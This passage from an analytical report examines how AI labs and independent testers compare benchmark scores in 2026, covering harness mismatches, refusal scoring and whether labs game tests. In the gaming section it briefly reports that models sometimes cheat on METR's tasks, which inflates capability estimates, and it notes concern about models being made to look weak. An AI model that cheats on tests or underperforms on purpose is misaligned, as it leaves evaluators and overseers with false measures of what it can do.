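The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), published the day after the launch, reported Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It also warned that nobody had independently reproduced the numbers and that OpenAI was comparing Astra with its own previous system rather than its rivals' latest models. Both warnings were wrong for the ARC-AGI-3 row, because ARC Prize had run those tests itself and the table included a score for Opus 5.

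The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Astra had reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. That finding comes from a run with the Provider Adapter harness, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, on a scale where a player who matched the baseline on every level would score 100%.

The Next Web later acknowledged that both articles had left out the harness, and said the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. Buntz (2026) had already reported both results on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. Willison also gave both, and pointed out that Fable 5 had no published score.

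### Other mismatches in the same table

Several other rows compare results obtained under different conditions. The table below gives the highest Claude score in each row and the main differences OpenAI describes in its footnotes.

| Test | Astra | Highest Claude score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) | Claude's scores include three changes that Anthropic made to the test |
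| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | The benchmark's authors ran Claude |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | Astra got an extra message about writing clean code |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (Fable 5.1) | Astra had no six-hour limit; the Claude score is from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 87.3% (Fable 5) | The Claude score is from Mythos |

OpenAI treated Anthropic's modified tests inconsistently. For BenchCAD, it used Claude scores from the modified test without saying whether Astra was tested on the same version. For OSWorld 2.0, it rejected the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card and used scores that the benchmark's developers had reproduced with the official settings. The second approach is fairer, but it left both Fable models without a score.

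A mismatched comparison can still be useful. If the mismatch favours the model that came second, the leader's advantage is probably real. On ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI credited Fable 5 with the score of a model that refuses less, and Astra still led by 5.4 points. On FrontierCode, Astra had the extra message and still came 0.2 points behind Fable 5. We can't tell whether the BenchCAD changes raised or lowered the scores.

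The rows also differ in who ran the rival models. Forlini reports that labs usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards. But OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. It presumably also ran them on its internal tests of design and data science, since outsiders can't run those.

OpenAI's computer-use safety test comes closer to a fair comparison because OpenAI used one generic harness for every company's model and left out the extra protections in its own products. OpenAI acknowledges that the providers' safeguards and computer tools still differed.

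Many cells in the launch table are empty. Of its 40 rows, 13 include no rival's score and only 8 include a score for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI says the two Fable models are missing from three science tests because they refused most of the questions, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini are missing from the same rows. Readers therefore can't infer anything from an empty cell about how the model would have done.

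The table also includes results that are unfavorable to Astra. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

### Anthropic's scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 results raise similar problems. R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's system cards and put them beside GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's launch materials. This extract leaves out Mythos Preview and the tests that involve neither coding nor browsing.

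| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | not available |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 88.0% | not listed | 84.3% | 84.4% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so their scores are easy to confuse. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but the system card lists that score for Mythos 5. The two scores differ by only about two tasks out of 731, but on Terminal-Bench the same mistake would add 3.7 points to Fable 5's score.

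Part of the Terminal-Bench gap probably comes from Fable's safeguards. When they flag a request, a weaker model can answer instead. Agentpedia, an online guide to AI agents, reports that this fallback happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, so Fable 5's 84.3% partly reflects the weaker model's performance. That score is a reasonable measure of what customers get, but Mythos 5's 88.0% is the better estimate of what the underlying model can do.

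Fable 5's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.5 on this test means little. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic used the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness, while GPT-5.5's score comes from OpenAI's Codex. A gap that small could also be due to chance.

The number of agents affects scores on BrowseComp, which tests web research. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. R&D World gives one score for GPT-5.5, 84.4%, without saying how many agents produced it. If a single agent did, Mythos 5's single-agent lead is 3.6 points, and using its team score instead would raise the lead to 8.9 points.

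### Who still reports SWE-bench?

Anthropic still reported both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026, so GPT-5.5 has no score for it. By the time OpenAI launched Astra, it had also dropped its support for Pro. The coding section of Astra's launch table has no SWE-bench row. It lists Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an internal test and an outside index.

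Comparing the two companies' latest models on SWE-bench therefore requires an outside test, such as the repaired version of Pro that Scale AI and Reflection AI published in October 2026.

Even if OpenAI still reported Verified scores, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Fable 5's 95.0% means it solved 475 of the 500 tasks, if Anthropic ran them all. At least 57 of those must be among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty. At scores this high, a lead of a few points could come from remembering or guessing what the hidden tests require.

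### Google's evaluation notes

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the notes for its May 2026 model Gemini 3.5 Flash, explains where the scores for individual tests came from. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are ARC Prize's verified results on the semi-private set, so one organisation tested every model. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the notes link to the official leaderboard, filtered to a single harness, Terminus 2. Google ran every model itself on a test of finding information in very long texts.

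The longest version of that last test uses about a million tokens of text. Google reports no scores for rival models on it because they couldn't take in that much text, so the empty cells here do reflect a real difference between the products.

Google's February 2026 notes for Gemini 3 Deep Think describe a less uniform approach. Google DeepMind took most of the rival models' scores from their developers' reports. It used results from the maximum reasoning setting where they existed and the best available results otherwise. For tests with no published score, such as the 2025 International Math Olympiad, Google ran the rival models itself through their official APIs.

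Copying a rival's published score tends to favour the rival, because the rival chose the harness and which result to publish. Running a rival's model through a plain API can put the model at a disadvantage, because the tester may not use the settings that suit it. Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was an example, even though the tester was neutral.

### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize launched its verification programme in November 2025. Labs and start-ups had been announcing their own ARC-AGI scores, which ARC Prize said could not be properly compared because the task sets and prompts differed. ARC Prize now counts a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks.

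ARC Prize currently requires providers to agree to keep none of the test data. The foundation also watches the gap between each model's public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows over time, the hidden tasks may have leaked or labs may have trained too closely on similar ones. This check becomes less useful as models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then has to shrink even without a leak.

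ARC Prize tests a model only once at each effort setting, so its scores depend partly on luck. It says when it has left out a setting, and it publishes its testing code and recordings of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Outsiders can therefore see how a model reached its score on a given game.

The ARC Prize Foundation calculates cost from retail prices, so a lab can't make its model look more efficient by giving the foundation a private discount. But a public price cut will make a model look more efficient even if it uses as much computing as before.

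ARC Prize publishes a result no later than 30 days after the model's public release, or 30 days after testing ends if the model is already public. This prevents a lab from hiding a bad score for a model it sells. The deadline doesn't cover versions that a lab tests and never releases, and a similar gap let Meta try 27 candidates on Chatbot Arena. For unreleased versions, ARC Prize relies on a separate rule that its tests are "not a development tool" and that labs shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback.

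François Chollet has described something close to such rounds. The Decoder quotes him as saying there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how best to test its models. The discussion was about test settings rather than improvements to the model, so it probably didn't break the rule. Still, settings like these raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and a smaller developer might not get the same attention.

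Small developers also find it harder to get a verified score. ARC Prize generally requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has too much to lose by tuning its model to one test. It lists other systems on its community leaderboard, where it doesn't normally check the scores.

### Donations and the academic panel

Some of the labs that ARC Prize tests also fund it. Five AI labs became sponsors in November 2025 to support development of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation discloses its donors and says they get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab.

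An academic panel also reviews the policy. Its current members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Melanie Mitchell, whose doubts about o3-preview's result are described earlier in this report. When ARC Prize announced the panel in 2025, it said the members would audit its testing process. Under the current policy, the panel does a high-level review and doesn't check every result.

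These safeguards can't rule out favouritism, but ARC Prize's record suggests that donations haven't stopped it from publishing low scores. On the day OpenAI announced 99.9% for Astra, the foundation also published the 62.7%.

### Runs above the $10,000 limit

Each of Astra's twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows for a single run on the semi-private tasks. The twelve runs cost $358,503 in total at retail prices.

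In its article on Astra, ARC Prize lists these costs without mentioning the $10,000 limit. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded that limit and promised to set a firm maximum for each game. The next month, its published runs of Opus 5 and Sol each cost more than twice the limit.

Keeping 55 games under $10,000 would require a maximum of about $182 per game. Astra's most expensive run averaged $905 per game, so any per-game maximum then in force must have been at least $905. ARC Prize may have decided that the old limit was impractical for long games, but neither the policy nor the Astra article gives this reason. In September 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard notes still stated that the leaderboard included only systems costing less than $10,000.

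Astra can still be compared with Opus 5 and Sol despite the breaches, because all three models exceeded the limit. But other systems have been held to a stricter standard. ARC Prize left o3-preview's 1,024-sample result off a leaderboard chart that showed only systems under $10,000. The policy also still caps running costs at $10,000 for outside developers who submit their own systems, while the most expensive Astra run cost about five times that.

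### What other independent testers found

The research firm Artificial Analysis combines results from several tests into one Intelligence Index. At Astra's launch, this index put it behind all three Claude models in OpenAI's table:

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 |
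| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 |

OpenAI included these scores in its launch table. Astra scored barely higher than Sol on the index but far higher on ARC-AGI-3. Both results can be accurate, because the index mostly tests abilities that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't. According to The Next Web, Astra improved on some of Artificial Analysis's tests and got worse on others, including banking support and scientific programming in Python.

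Two tests can also share a name but measure different things. OpenAI reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. On a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. OpenAI's test seems to measure false claims that a model makes about its own abilities, while the other test uses factual questions. Both found a large improvement, but comparing OpenAI's 4.2% for Astra with another model's rate from Artificial Analysis would badly mislead a reader.

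Scores from different versions of an index aren't comparable either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index around its June 2026 launch. By September, its score had dropped to 62.1, probably because the index had changed. Comparing Fable 5's June score with Astra's September score would give a gap of 3.7 points instead of 0.9.

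Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 soon after Astra's launch, adding harder tasks and more private test sets. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests, including FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 but not SWE-bench.

### How should a tester score a refusal?

Independent testers also disagree about what to do when a model won't answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Through the API, Fable 5 refused these questions unless the tester had chosen to let Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic, and testers had to search the logs to find out when it had happened.

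*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several testers scored Fable 5 when it refused a question and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score, which affected about 8% of the tasks in its index. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second with the fallback answers included, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures.

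Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports scores with and without the tasks on which Opus 4.8 worked as a fallback for Fable 5. When those tasks are left out, Fable 5 scored 22.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. When they are included, GPT-5.5's lead grows from 1 point to 2, with Fable 5 at 22.0% and GPT-5.5 at 24.0%.

The score that counts refusals as failures is the most relevant one for a user with biology questions, since a refusal doesn't help them. It is unsuitable for estimating the underlying model's ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The blended score suits a customer who will have the fallback switched on.

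### What shared rules can't fix

Shared rules are expensive to update. When ARC Prize changed its ARC-AGI-3 prompt, retesting the older models would have cost too much, so its leaderboard mixed results from two prompts. Most independent testers would struggle to pay for a full set of runs like Astra's.

Using one harness for every model doesn't make a test neutral if the harness suits some models better than others, as the dispute over Sol showed. Adding a second harness with each provider's own settings helps if the tester runs it for every model.

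Testers also need the labs' cooperation. ARC Prize got too little time with Opus 5 to run ARC-AGI-3 at more than one effort setting. It initially refused to test Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping every user's prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the hidden tasks. ARC Prize has since listed scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the two older versions of ARC-AGI, so the data rule may not be the only reason neither has an ARC-AGI-3 score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026.

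Sometimes testers can't use an API. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI entered problems by hand in the Gemini app. The app gave the model access to web search and code execution, which other models might not have had. Google also described the public model as a "variation" of the one that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. The results were useful to people who had the app but couldn't confirm the Olympiad score.

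### A checklist for comparing two scores

Before comparing two scores, check that the following match:

- the benchmark version and the set of tasks, including any that the tester changed or left out
- the kind of model tested, meaning either the public version of both or a version of both with fewer safeguards
- the harness, prompt and tools, or the use of each provider's own settings for both models
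- the reasoning effort and the limits on time, turns and spending
- the number of attempts, and whether the tester picked the best answer or the best run
- the grader, and the treatment of refusals, crashes and fallback answers

Even if everything matches, the gap between two scores has to be larger than chance would explain. For two models that each solve about 80% of 500 tasks, the gap has to be about 5 points if we treat the scores as independent. Comparing the models task by task typically lowers this threshold, to about 3.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 meet these conditions, as far as ARC Prize has described its tests. The 99.9% and 7.8% in the launch table do not, because the harnesses were different.

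## Are the labs gaming the tests or measuring what their systems can do?

People who accuse a lab of gaming a benchmark may mean that it trained a model on the answers, trained it for the test's format, chose favourable test conditions or published only its better results. Some of these practices mislead people more than others, and some can mislead without anyone intending it.

### Four meanings of gaming

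| Practice | Example | Does it need intent? | Variant of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a SWE-bench fix from the task's identifier | No | Causal |
| Training for the format | OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 public ARC puzzles | No, but large-scale practice is deliberate | Causal |
| Choosing favourable conditions | o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle | Someone has to choose, but not in order to mislead | Causal, and regressional if the chosen setup was also lucky |
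| Selective reporting | OpenAI's Astra table gives the highest score at any effort | Someone has to choose, but not in order to mislead | Regressional |

Any of the four also becomes adversarial if the lab does it to mislead the people who rely on the score.

Training on answers does the most damage, because it can raise a score without making the model better. It can happen by accident, because a lab that collects text from the web will pick up some of SWE-bench's fixes unless it filters them out. If a model recites a fix, that shows it was trained on the fix, but not whether the lab intended this.

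Selective reporting can happen without anyone planning it. Forlini reports that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate their own results and send them to a central team for publication. If each team sends the highest number it can defend, the published table will be too favourable.

Models sometimes cheat without the lab's help. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours. That estimate rises to more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

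### The case against the labs

Critics point first to the labs' financial incentives. Reiter (2025) points out that an ordinary software company has no reason to cheat on its own tests, because it uses them to find bugs before its customers do. He argues that AI companies, however, seem to regard benchmarks as marketing tools that raise their valuations. Forlini adds that high scores help a company hire researchers, and that OpenAI may go public in 2027. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.

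Critics can point to choices that raised the labs' scores as well as to the labs' motive, which isn't proof by itself. Honest mistakes should lower a lab's scores about as often as they raise them. Yet OpenAI announced o3 with a score from a version that used more computing than any it sold, and Meta advertised Llama 4 with the rating of a version it didn't release. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The paper calls benchmarks "a tool of power", but says that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

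Labs also choose which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities. The paper concludes that benchmarks now work as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress.

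A lab with hundreds of tests to choose from can nearly always find some on which it leads. But we can't tell from the survey why the labs chose the tests they did. Models that generate images, audio or video were eligible, and these need different tests from a coding model. The researchers also left out system cards, where a lab may publish results that its announcement omits.

The choices are hard to check when labs disclose little about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports of chemical and biological risk tests against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests, and found that practice varied considerably. The researchers suggested some easy improvements, such as giving the number of questions and the scores of human experts. Security may be a good reason to withhold sample questions about weapons, but not the number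 of questions.

Marketing can't fully explain this, because a high score on a weapons test is bad news for the lab. Academic practice isn't much better. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 16.0% of which reported any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing models.

Missing details about how a test was run can leave a large discrepancy in scores unexplained. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It believed different settings were responsible but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature.

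### The case for testing at full strength

A lab can answer that testing a model under weak conditions is also misleading, and sometimes more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this argument from its own results. *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short hacking challenges only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

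Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures how long a hacking task, in human working time, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A safety team using the smaller budget would have underestimated both the danger and how quickly it was growing.

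More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the technical study behind these findings. It gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, including 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and added data from two hacking tests. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition they were told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other they got no feedback.

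That feedback helped most on SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing it is reasonable in a hacking test, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It is less reasonable for a coding product, because a customer with a new bug has no hidden tests the model can use to decide when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. OpenAI's Astra table instead gives one score per test, the highest at any effort level.

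METR's advice to safety testers resembles what critics call gaming. METR (2024) tells them to use the best harness available and the highest-scoring version of the model. If a task fails because of a crash or refusal, they may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success. METR is suspicious of reruns that lower the score, because a developer that wants to avoid safety restrictions has a reason to make its model look weak.

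METR's recommendations also include protections that a launch table lacks. Testers adjust the model and harness on one set of tasks and take the score from another. If the model does much better on the first set, they may have tuned it too closely to those tasks. They also read the failed runs and write a report explaining them. METR had not tried the full procedure when it published these recommendations, and called them informed guesses.

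Testing at full strength can also be defended on commercial grounds, since customers buy a model together with its harness. This is a good defence of Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because any developer can use the same settings, but not of o3-preview's 1,024 attempts. It is also incomplete for ChatGPT users, because OpenAI acknowledges that its published scores come from the best possible conditions and may differ slightly from what ChatGPT delivers.

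Labs have also published evidence against benchmarks they had promoted. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and later reported its faults. It then reported faults in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended. OpenAI says a flawed test can misrepresent the safety case for a model, so it has a reason to want accurate scores.

Publishing those faults partly served OpenAI's interest. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 80.3% on the test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. But Scale AI's later repairs to its own benchmark confirmed that the faults were real.

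The argument for testing models at full strength justifies high scores, but not unequal comparisons. OpenAI's launch table compared Astra, run with retained reasoning and compaction, with GPT-5.6 Sol, run without them. The table gave Sol's score as 7.8%, although OpenAI knew from its own earlier test that this understated what Sol could do. We can't tell whether anyone meant to mislead, since 7.8% was also Sol's only official score.

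### What should gaming look like in the data?

If a lab trained its model on the answers, the model should do worse on hidden or newly written tasks than on old public ones. The evidence for this is stronger on SWE-bench than on ARC-AGI. Three models scored 6 to 11 points lower on SWE-bench when the code was disguised, while o3-preview's gap between public and hidden ARC-AGI puzzles could have been chance.

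Hidden tasks offer less protection than they seem to. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied benchmarks on which the best models' scores have bunched together near the top. They say their findings challenge the assumption that private test sets protect a benchmark. A model can still practise the format of a test even if secrecy prevents it from memorising the answers.

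If labs relied on unusually favourable conditions, scores should fall when outsiders test the public model. Epoch AI checked this by running GPQA Diamond on eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different company. None of the published scores differed significantly from its own results. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

The test could still have missed small exaggerations, because it would have flagged a lab's score only if it was about 4 to 6 points higher than Epoch AI's. Seven of the eight scores came from the labs, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

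GPQA also gives a lab little choice in how to run the test. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the harness matters much less than it does for a coding agent or a game. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, four labs' own scores in February 2026 were 4 to 7 points higher than those from a common harness.

In the GPQA comparison, Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8% in Meta's test and 67.0% in Epoch AI's. Meta had used a different version of the model to get its Chatbot Arena rating. A misleading score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a lab's other scores are misleading.

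### Do models do better on the tests that labs report?

Selective reporting and training for particular tests should both make models look better on the benchmarks that labs publish than on those they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this difference. They first put models and benchmarks on a single scale:

predicted score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

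Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

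They then took 9 recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight large labs had published a score, and 10 on which none had, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. On average, the estimate was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that labs report. At 0.55 units a year, that is about a fifth of a year's progress, although the paper calls it a sixth. On a benchmark where *α* is 1, a difference of 0.12 would raise a score from 50% to 53%.

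Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences this large (the average p-value was 0.22), so Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of gaming. The result makes a very large industry-wide effect unlikely, but with 19 benchmarks the test could miss a moderate one. Averaging over many labs could also hide heavy gaming by one of them. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of its five authors.

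### Why do scores rise together?

Scores on different tests rise together, which would not necessarily happen if labs were only learning to pass particular tests. Zhu analysed 96 combinations of model and effort setting that had scores on all 12 tests on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026. One organisation had tested every model with the same harness. A single weighted average of the tests accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

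Epoch AI also found that benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 for tests of the same kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

This is good evidence against the idea that labs have improved only on the tests they advertise, but it can't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same scores. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or the abilities may be separate and the labs may be paying to improve each of them because customers want them all.

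Epoch AI found a little evidence that models have separate abilities. After removing the general pattern from its data, it found a weaker one, nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models tended to do well at operating software but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that effort didn't fully carry over to other subjects.

A lead on SWE-bench may therefore reflect a lab's priorities more than its overall progress. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores across 34 models. Its formula predicts that a model with 80% on Verified will score about 87% on GPQA, give or take 16 points. Anthropic's models tended to be stronger at coding than expected from their GPQA scores, and Google's tended to be weaker.

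*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns against a similar overgeneralization within programming. SWE-bench measures how well a model resolves reported issues, but developers present gains on it as gains in general coding ability, and readers then exaggerate the claim further.

### Can an inflated score reflect real progress?

A score can be too high and still reflect a real improvement. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the best open-source harness of the time. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% with a very simple harness, a rise of 42 points. The largest effect of familiarity researchers have measured on the full benchmark is about 11 points. Even if we subtract all 11 points from the newer model's score and none from the older model's, a gain of about 31 points remains.

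Inflation on this scale can't account for those 18 months of progress, but it can easily change which of two rival labs appears to be ahead.

Later models have also exceeded o3's disputed scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, which customers could use, scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, above o3-preview's 87.5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a corrected version of FrontierMath, above the 25.2% that OpenAI had reported for o3 on the original.

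These results show that o3-preview was a sign of what was coming, and anyone who dismissed its score as a trick would have badly underestimated the next year of progress. The results don't show that the o3 on sale in April 2025 could match the preview, or that OpenAI had explained the ARC training clearly enough. They also don't settle whether o3-preview could reason well about unfamiliar puzzles, since GPT-5.2 Pro may have been trained on ARC puzzles too.

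Later progress can't justify Llama 4's Chatbot Arena rating even in this limited way, because Meta used one version's rating to advertise a different version that people could download that day.
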